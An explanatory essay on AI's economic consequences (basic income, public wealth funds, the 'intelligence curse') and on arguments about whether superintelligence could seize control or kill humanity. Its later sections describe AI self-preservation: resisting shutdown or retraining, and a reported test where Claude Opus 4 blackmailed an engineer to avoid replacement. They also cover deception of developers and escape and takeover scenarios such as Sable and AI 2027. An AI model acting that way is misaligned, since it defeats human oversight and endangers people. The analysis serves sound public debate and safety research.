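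Some people would leave distribution to the market. The investor Garry Tan replied to Trammell and Patel that open markets do far more for people than redistribution. Competition does lower prices, but energy and materials keep them above zero, and someone with no income can't pay even a low price. thezvi reports Tan's reply in *Dos Capital* and considers his position suicidal once labour income has gone. He adds that keeping everyone comfortable would cost little compared with total wealth, so private charity might also pay for it.

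Thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI, accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but rejects their premises, above all the assumption that people would still own the capital. He argues that AI systems allowed to hold property would make the best investments and end up with nearly everything, while banning them from owning anything would make it hard for them to trade. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law for protection against a superintelligence to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea.

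If people did stay in control, thezvi wouldn't much mind the inequality. He would happily live on ten million dollars a year while other people owned galaxies. Patel does mind, and thezvi concedes that there is a practical reason to side with him. Great wealth tends to become political power, which its holders could use to abolish the tax that supports everyone else.

### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every person. Elon Musk wants a larger version. In *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, Rajan (2026) quotes him calling for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more cautious. In *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, Hogg (2026) reports that he would begin with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for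 people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a basic income funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

Others say people are owed the money. Supporters of *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatures, want a permanent income floor because, they argue, AI was built from everyone's writing, images and publicly funded research. This argument applies even to people who still have jobs.

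The taxes are the hard part, because owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move themselves. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, but at 100% this takes a year or less. Faster growth would therefore make it harder for any one country to keep a tax on capital. They propose a steep tax coordinated among all countries, but admit that rapid growth would also make coordination harder, since a tax haven might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

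Land is an attractive alternative to tax because nobody can move it, but Trammell and Patel put the income from all natural resources at no more than 5% of the world total. In the worked example, that is at most 50 units, so a government that took all of it would raise at most half as much as the 10% levy.

It is also hard to decide when to introduce a tax. Albrecht argues that as long as labour still matters, a tax on capital lowers wages because it leaves workers with fewer machines to work with. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it early, before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. A tax that starts small and rises as labour's share of income falls might address both concerns, provided the later increases don't depend on the goodwill of later governments.

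Trials of unconditional cash can show how much people save, whether they go back to school, and how much less they work. They provide much less evidence about an economy without jobs. A typical trial pays a small group for a few years with outside money, while landlords, employers and shops carry on as before. Giving 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years costs $36 million, but giving every American adult the same monthly amount would cost around $3 trillion a year and would change taxes and rents in ways that no small trial can detect.

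Basic income trials can measure whether recipients stop working, as critics often ask, but that would hardly matter in a fully automated economy. People would need to know whether the payments would continue for fifty years when they had nothing to bargain with, and no trial with a fixed end date can test that.

### A share in the machines

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used to favour cash payments. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he no longer thought fixed payments were enough on their own, and wanted people to have an ownership stake through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". A share keeps pace with growth, whereas a payment fixed at 100 would fall from a tenth of the economy to a hundredth if output rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

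In April 2026, OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund. According to the proposal as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would include citizens who have no money in financial markets. The Decoder reports that it would pay proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens. The same document, it reports, recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". The company's own spending on them is modest so far, consisting of research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

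In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic mentions workers harmed by AI as one concern. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, this brings the shares meant for public purposes to roughly 20%, counting the founders' promise to give away 80% of their own equity and a scheme to match employees' donations.

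These sums are large for philanthropy but small for a universal income. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, 5% would be $50 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $150 to each person in the United States. The extra shares could matter more, depending on terms the company has yet to publish. If each 50% step is measured from the original baseline, a tenfold rise in value could add 36% of the company, but if each step is measured from the one before, it would add only 10%. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public won't hold the shares directly. Musk recommended giving them straight to the public. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that he also said he intends to give every child in America one share in his company SpaceX in 2027.

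Outside the companies, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes a "universal basic share" in the profits of the global economy. His *Why a universal basic income is not enough* cites the *World Inequality Report 2026*, which found that the richest 0.001% of people hold three times as much wealth as the poorest half of humanity. A basic income would not close that gap, and he considers the gap itself a danger to democracy. He concedes that if one country adopted the scheme alone, capital flight could devastate its economy. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it. His proposal is not government policy.

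Norway shows that a country can share out a windfall on this scale. Its fund, built from oil income, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian state holds the capital collectively. If people owned individual shares instead, they could sell them, and in an economy without wages, those who sold would have no way to earn the money back, nor would their children. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to cap how fast people can spend what they own. A cap would protect people, but it would also take away some of the control that makes ownership attractive.

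### Why governments might not share

Companies and rich individuals can give away shares or money, but they can also stop giving. A lasting income for everyone probably needs a government that wants to tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI would weaken governments' reasons to do this. A modern state gets most of its revenue from taxing people and companies, and it collects more when its citizens are more productive. Schools, roads, fair courts and free speech therefore partly pay for themselves, and workers can bargain because others need their work. If AI does the work, the revenue comes from AI companies, and educating a child does not increase it. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school.

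Competition between states makes this worse, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that a state that no longer depends on its citizens for tax revenue loses one of its main incentives to let them take part in government.

Drago and Laine take the idea from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slow growth and a lot of poverty. They expect the new curse to be stronger, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. They suggest that a rich country would be on the way to the curse if it began to rely on company taxes as Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

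Oil states have a mixed record. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Omani child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that policy in such countries depends on what rulers think they must do to stay in power. *Position* wrongly lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

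In the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what oil does to a country. The authors answered with research on how a state's sources of money shape its institutions, including in nineteenth-century Peru, which abolished other taxes while it could live on guano sales. Another commenter thought economic pressure would act too slowly to matter much compared with a coup or mass propaganda that uses AI. The authors replied that a coup becomes easier once most people have no economic role, which is a good argument for the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

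Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think a democracy would find redistribution easier than it does today, because it would no longer have to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. They also doubt that voters must lose their power when they lose their jobs. People can have power because production needs them or because they can cause destruction, and AI might spread that second kind of power widely. Societies would have to maintain such power on purpose, just as people whose work no longer keeps them fit go to the gym.

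People's capacity for violence is an uncomfortable basis for a welfare state, and thezvi doubts that it would work, since their share of that capacity would also shrink towards zero. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Its experience suggests a different defence, settling who owns the windfall while voters still have power. Drago and Laine would also pursue technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, but Trammell and Patel call any programme to preserve labour's importance permanently hopeless.

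### A machine that governs for people's benefit

An aligned machine in charge of the government would avoid the intelligence curse. It would provide for people because that was its goal, even though it wouldn't need their taxes or votes. It might also solve the problem of capital flight. Trammell and Patel have a faint hope that AI could enforce a worldwide capital tax by catching tax evaders quickly and committing to punishments that human governments would be tempted to waive.

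Sohn's government by machines is one version of this arrangement, and Banks's Culture novels portray it most attractively. Its weakness is that people would have no remedy if the machine were wrong about what is good for them. They couldn't vote it out, strike or withhold taxes. The people in "With Folded Hands" lose their freedom this way.

One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* proposed a more limited guardian. A treaty would restrict it to a fixed share of resources and to helping in ways that strengthen people, such as teaching them what humanity has already discovered. It could also protect them from disasters such as nuclear war. Educated workers would remain useful, but only because the guardian would not do most of the work that was supposed to make everyone rich.

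### Whether a life without needed work is good

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for a 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence, asks what people would live for if everyone did receive a generous share. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines a "solved world" in which human effort isn't needed for any practical purpose. Most earlier utopias were shallower, in that people still face scarcity and illness but handle them better, as *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains.

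Bostrom's problem goes beyond the loss of jobs. In his *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains that AI could do almost anything better than people could, including their self-improvement. Studying a language, for instance, would be pointless if a machine could give someone the ability to speak it. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes how the argument applies even to parenthood. If an AI nanny raised children better than their parents could, every hour of "D.I.Y. parenting" would do the child some harm.

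The parenting example assumes that the point of raising a child is for the child to turn out well. Many parents and children would say that their relationship is also part of the point, and a nanny can't supply that. Games are an easier case, because people still enjoy playing chess with each other even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But most chess players have other things in their lives that depend on them, so their enjoyment doesn't show that a life of only games would satisfy anyone.

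Agatonović (2025) is more worried, because work has traditionally been a way for people to fulfil themselves. Unemployed people today have usually lost income and standing as well as work, so their unhappiness may not support his worry about a society where everyone is provided for and nobody works. There, nobody need lose either. Bostrom doesn't settle the matter in *Deep Utopia*. In the post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a reviewer who complains that the book surveys the possible answers and then runs out of time.

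Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, objects that Bostrom forgets inequality, because however equal people are in utopia, some will be "more equal than others". Who controls the machines therefore affects how free people are to find a purpose. Someone with a secure share of the wealth could spend ten years writing poetry, even badly, but someone living on an owner's charity would have to consider whether the owner approved.

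## How a superintelligence could destroy humanity

In *R.U.R.*, the robots rise up against the people who use them as slaves. Most people who now warn of extinction have a colder process in mind, in which the machine need not feel anything about humans at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers train a very capable AI system, and it ends up with goals they did not intend.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so the system has a reason to seek both.
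3. The system becomes able to overpower people.
4. It uses that ability.
5. Everyone dies.

Joe Carlsmith makes a more careful version of this argument, which the philosopher Thorstad (2026) restates and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith adds that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and that an aligned system will be much harder to build than a misaligned one that still looks good enough to use. He concludes only that humanity will permanently lose its power, which he counts as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. This weaker conclusion makes his argument easier to defend than the five steps, because he doesn't have to explain how a machine would kill eight billion people.

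### Goals that nobody intended

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore devote all its skill to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is the usual reply to the view that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to leave it alone.

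Bostrom leaves open the possibility that some moral facts would move any fully rational being, but he claims that a machine could lack that part of rationality and still plan extremely well. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent.

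The thesis covers only which machines are possible. To judge which ones developers are likely to build, theorists look at how training goes wrong. One problem is reward misspecification, where developers reward something measurable that isn't quite what they want. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead. Another problem is goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong goal from its training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys turned out to value the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

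Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares draw a similar lesson from evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and invented contraception. Developers don't write an AI's goals either. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will pursue once it has options it lacked in training.

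Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen and that developers will miss some, but he doubts they would be anywhere near bad enough to destroy humanity. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To sacrifice humanity, a system must either give almost no weight to people losing all their power, or value something else so much that it outweighs them. (The latter is close to what Yudkowsky meant when he said that a tenth of a machine's desires could be enough to use up the nearby galaxies.) Thorstad adds that many of the known examples come from very simple systems, whereas modern language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer as fast as possible by giving every living person tumours to test drugs on. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which he calls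 far from the best model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is weak evidence. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine can know exactly what people would find monstrous without caring. A machine planning a takeover would also refuse, since, as Thorstad himself points out, it would be unlikely to announce its plans. What a system does is more informative than what it says in a chat, and Amadori and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Blackmail in a staged test is still far less extreme than killing everyone. There is good evidence that AI systems can pick up goals nobody intended, but the case that those goals would be extreme enough to end humanity still rests on argument.

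### From almost any goal to power

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, starts with a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argues, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program this behaviour, because the robot can't win games while it is switched off and can win more of them with more computers. In a talk on the same subject, posted on his website as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk* (2009), he compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". By "drives" he means tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, so he is arguing for careful design more than predicting doom.

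Bostrom generalized this as instrumental convergence. He argues that certain intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that people don't normally have a drive to file their tax returns, but they file them anyway because not filing causes trouble that interferes with their other goals.

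Survival is one of these aims. Bostrom thinks an agent's interest in keeping its present goals is in a sense even more basic, especially for software, which can survive as a copy. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips and its makers give it a different goal, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. This is a large part of why theorists worry about getting goals right the first time. Bostrom lists exceptions here too. An agent might rewrite its own goals to make its promises believable or to become more compassionate.

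Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. They treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aim to show that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping one's options open. A much simplified example gives the flavour. An agent can let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or it can keep running, which leaves it a choice of nine others. Now rank the ten outcomes at random. Each is equally likely to come top, so nine rankings out of ten give the agent a reason to keep running. If a running agent has *n* outcomes to choose from, the share is

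$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which approaches one as the options multiply.

The example also shows the limits of this kind of proof. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and they will try to train one that accepts being turned off when its operators want. Preferring to stay on also doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to conquer the world.

Thorstad builds his main objection on that gap. He argues that power may help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks the leading arguments show that power is useful, then rely on the much stronger claim that machines would take all of it.

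A defender can answer that Thorstad's restraint comes from his values, and that nobody knows whether a machine would share them. Nor does the argument need most machines to be ruthless, since Carlsmith requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Both answers are fair, but they make the argument depend less on instrumental convergence and more on how badly training goes wrong, and on whether people and other machines could stop the few systems that turned out ruthless.

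### Becoming able to overpower people

According to Amadori and colleagues, virtually everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon also thinks that people could not control it if developers built it before solving alignment. Many heads of AI companies share that view but are more hopeful that a solution will arrive in time. This consensus does not include experts who doubt that superintelligence is near.

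The same survey lists several ways a system might escape control. It could copy itself onto hardware of its own, become so useful to power grids and armies that nobody dared to switch it off, or win over the people in charge. Sam Altman has said he expects AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares combine such methods in a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers leave it working on hard mathematical problems, and it reasons in a form they cannot read. It concludes that further training would change its goals, and finds a way to avoid that. Its copies get out onto the internet, where it acquires money and human helpers. It later causes a pandemic. The survivors are short of workers and desperate for treatments, so they give AI more and more computers and robots, until the machines no longer need humans.

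The story isn't meant as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a chess amateur facing a far stronger player, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact plan. But chess players start with equal pieces, and even a world champion would lose to a beginner if he had only a king. The outcome therefore depends on the resources the machine starts with as well as its intelligence.

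*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a longer scenario with two endings. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes it as an attempt at a detailed prediction, with a decision point near the end of 2027 that may or may not lead to human extinction. By then the leading American AI company has evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese rival is close behind, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

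In the "race" ending, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. People come to rely on the successor so much that losing it would feel, in a line Amadori and colleagues quote, like having no laptop and "being abandoned by your best friend". Governments afraid of falling behind let it build a huge robot industry. When people become an obstacle, it kills them. Some bioengineered creatures remain. They are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", and they sit in something like offices and excitedly approve of whatever is going on.

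In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who discover its deception. The company shuts it down and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. From these it develops a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and the story ends with a deal with China and enormous wealth. The committee members also gain extraordinary power over everyone else, and could establish a dictatorship if they chose. Humanity survives in this ending because a few people make the right decision and the researchers then solve alignment quickly.

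*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal academics and a Google vice president), questions whether such stories are physically plausible. They stress that AI systems depend on people for energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A machine could do without humans only after it had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, cable-laying and the logistics between them. They expect this to take a long time, because robots improve much more slowly than software, which can be copied instantly. Each major step would also be what they call a checkpoint, when people could see the danger growing and intervene. Until the automation was complete, they argue, a superintelligence would recognise that it needed people and try to preserve them.

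The objection works well against a machine that tries to seize the world overnight from a data centre, but less well against one that waits. In both scenarios, people build most of the robots themselves, because robots are useful and rivals are building them too. The abundance story requires the same self-sufficient machine industry, so anyone who wants that abundance is hoping that society will pass most of these checkpoints. A checkpoint also protects people only if they recognise it, and a profitable new robot factory doesn't look like a warning. But waiting is risky for the machine, because it must hide its aims for years while engineers study it and train possible replacements. In *AI 2027*, the engineers do catch it.

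Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is a good argument against treating intelligence as the cause of extinctions, but it is not reassuring about AI, because the plants did their damage as a side effect, without hostile intentions.

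### Why people would die

Critch, an AI researcher, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, define an omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and they classify omnicides by who intended to kill. The categories are unintentional omnicide, then omnicide intended by a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes in the one listed first. An omnicide counts as intentional even if the intention was to kill only some people, just as a murderer is responsible for killing bystanders.

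They illustrate each category with a story, and say that none of these is inevitable.

| Who means to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve. |
| States | Countries that no longer need each other's trade hand their borders to drones with fixed rules for retaliation. Small clashes escalate into a world war. |
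| Institutions | Robotics companies that can supply and defend themselves go to war with governments. One of them releases deadly pathogens and keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain with. |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds, then carry it out. |
| AI | A social media system seeks control to protect itself from shutdown, wins a war with the help of human allies, and later uses the remaining people as raw material. |

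The categories show who does the killing but not always why. In the last story, the AI first fights people because they could switch it off, then kills the survivors years later because it has a use for the material. Arguing against the story requires a different objection to each motive.

**Killing people to prevent a rival.** A superintelligence might have little to fear from people directly, but people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which could be a serious rival. Killing everyone would remove that danger, but so would taking away people's advanced chips and monitoring their laboratories. A machine powerful enough to hunt down every human could presumably do this instead. The danger of a rival is therefore a stronger reason to disarm people than to exterminate them.

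**Killing people as a side effect.** Yudkowsky's best-known remark on the subject is that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. A machine with a use for farmland or sunlight could starve people without deciding that they should die. There is a separate dispute about how much it would gain by using the Earth, when space has far more to offer. In the table's unintentional story, most people die this way because farming no longer pays, though the machines also kill some violent protesters "as pests". This doesn't require a power-hungry AI, because people give up their influence through steps that each look reasonable. The story is weakest in its politics, since human voters must grant robots rights and let them become a majority before food runs short.

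**Killing people in a war.** The machines may do exactly what their owners want. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, leaders try to look tough by writing red lines into their drones' instructions, and a leader who later softens the rules looks weak. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have looked at ways AI could cause a major war and think it probably won't, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight is a further safeguard. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, governments remove some of those safeguards, and drones that retaliate within seconds leave a president no time to calm things down. RAND's argument is convincing as long as governments keep people in charge of escalation.

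**Killing people on a human's orders.** The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates this kind of catastrophe, which includes an extinction-level war fought with aligned AI, from takeovers by misaligned machines. Solving alignment doesn't prevent it and could make it worse, since an obedient machine won't refuse. Very few people want everyone dead, including themselves and their families, but Critch and Tsimerman list several motives for it, such as revenge for humanity's crimes, a wish to end suffering, and a desire to give AI a fresh start without humans. If AI made the means easy to obtain, a few such people might be enough. The danger would depend on whether everyone else could use AI to detect and stop them.

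### Whether anything could kill everyone

All these motives run into a practical problem, which is that humans are very hard to wipe out. There are more than eight billion of them, they live on every continent, and many would hide. The most direct attempt to assess the problem is a RAND study from May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

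The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about the danger. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, with no survivors, and not whether it would want to. They examined three familiar dangers that an AI might exploit.

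The RAND team expects that some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 8,000, a disease would have to kill 99.9999% of them. Isolated communities would also shut themselves off, so an AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The team could not determine whether an AI could do all this, and did not rule it out.

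Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But deliberate warming with much stronger greenhouse gases could, in principle, make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that might refute the team's hypothesis, though it found AI's role unclear.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
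- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

The last of these is a version of Richards and colleagues' checkpoint argument. An AI that killed most people today would soon lose its electricity, and the survivors would outlast it. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

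He also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That is true of the three dangers the team studied, which an AI would have to use as weapons. The team did not study a machine economy that spreads over the world's farmland, so the finding doesn't rule out extinction as a side effect.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) criticizes RAND's method. It argues that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three dangers that researchers already know about, and that three people cannot predict what something far smarter than themselves would invent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that the critics should then give a counterexample. The critics are right that a list of known threats can't rule out others, but the commenter also has a point, because nobody can refute a threat that hasn't been named.

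The Observatory's better argument is that a conqueror doesn't need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had gained control could then kill the rest by any means, and it would have no need to hurry if its control were permanent. It could, for example, order some people to kill others, as human regimes have done with very simple weapons.

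This changes the question from whether a machine could kill everyone to whether it could make everyone obey. The example of Rotterdam favors the argument, because the bombers belonged to a state whose large army had already invaded, and the Germans then needed soldiers and officials to occupy the Netherlands. An AI would need robots or willing humans to do the same. Still, finding collaborators is much easier than finding every survivor on a remote island, and the RAND study doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't do it.

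### Disasters short of extinction

RAND's strict definition of extinction also excludes some horrifying outcomes, so showing that extinction is difficult does not show that AI is safe. The disease that leaves 800,000 survivors kills more than eight billion people. Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic" even though he expects people to survive it, and RAND warns that a smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

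Warnings about "doom" often include permanent loss of control as well as extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the word to mean literal extinction, and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or the end of human control over society. Amadori and colleagues named the "extinction doctrine" after the outcome its adherents most often predict, but they consider the other predicted outcomes similar in scale and just as irreversible. Loss of control could also come years before extinction. David Dalrymple, a researcher they quote, expects an irrecoverable loss of control in one to five years and human extinction in ten to twenty.

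Some philosophers question whether even extinction would be a catastrophe in the sense Carlsmith's argument requires. Thorstad mentions the view that creating extra happy people does not make the world better, and the view that wiser and more numerous successors might replace humanity. These arguments concern the value of future generations and do not justify killing people who are already alive.

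Another complaint is that talk of extinction does harm now. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite harm outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, so it ends the discussion. They would rather have governments focus their limited attention on surveillance, manipulation, biased decisions and lost jobs. They argue that rules designed for a rogue superintelligence might even hinder that work, because limits on the open release of AI models could make AI companies less transparent and help them become monopolies.

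The comparison with Pascal fails if the possible loss is finite and its probability isn't tiny. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, which a government could weigh against other dangers. The point about attention is stronger, but the two agendas overlap. Richards and colleagues agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command, and want research into AI systems that manipulate people. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. Somebody also has to watch the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues rely on, and that work has to start before robots can run the power stations.

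## Whether machines would need, rule or keep humans

Slavery pays only if the slave's work is worth more than the cost of feeding, housing and guarding the slave, and only if the master has no cheaper way to get the work done. Suppose a technician's day of work is worth $100 to an AI that runs a power station, and the technician would take the job for $60. If food and shelter cost $20 a day and guards cost $50, slavery costs $70, so hiring the technician is cheaper. If cameras and drones cut the cost of guarding to $10, slavery costs $30 and is cheaper than hiring.

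Slavery stops being profitable once machines can do the work cheaply. If a robot can do a technician's work for $5 a day, the technician's food and shelter cost four times what the work is worth. Enslavement by machines therefore makes economic sense only while AI can overpower people but can't yet replace them.

### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living

Some economists expect people to keep finding work however good machines become. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In this example, a machine and a person can each produce designs or carry out repairs:

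| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up two designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a design. Suppose the person does the repairs and receives one design for each. In an hour, the person does two repairs and gets two designs, instead of the one they could have made themselves. The machine would have needed 12 minutes for those two repairs. In that time it makes four designs, gives the person two and keeps two.

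Both sides gain, but the person may still not earn enough to live on from two designs an hour. An hour of the person's work saves 12 minutes of machine time, so no one would pay more for it than those 12 minutes cost. If machines are scarce and rent for $500 an hour, the person can earn up to $100 an hour. If factories can make as many machines as anyone wants, and the machines rent for $1 an hour, the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

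In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that as long as computing power is limited and has more valuable uses, people might do the rest of the work, perhaps for high pay. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on LessWrong, compares AGIs to highly skilled workers, who can't teach at a university while working on an assembly line. One commenter replied that if a robot cost a twentieth as much as a human worker, any company that kept its human staff would go out of business. The two sides mostly disagree about how many robots there would be.

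In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) considers a technology that can substitute for people in every kind of work. He acknowledges that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but argues that such a technology could break the pattern. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car.

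Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the comparison further in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The usual argument from comparative advantage assumes that the workers stay alive, but owners sent horses to the glue factory when their work no longer paid for their hay. He adds that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but often gained more by taking their land. A machine might likewise get more out of the land and energy that support a person than out of anything the person could sell. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect some trade between people and machines that respect each other's property, but it can't show that machines would respect people's property.

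### How long machines would need people

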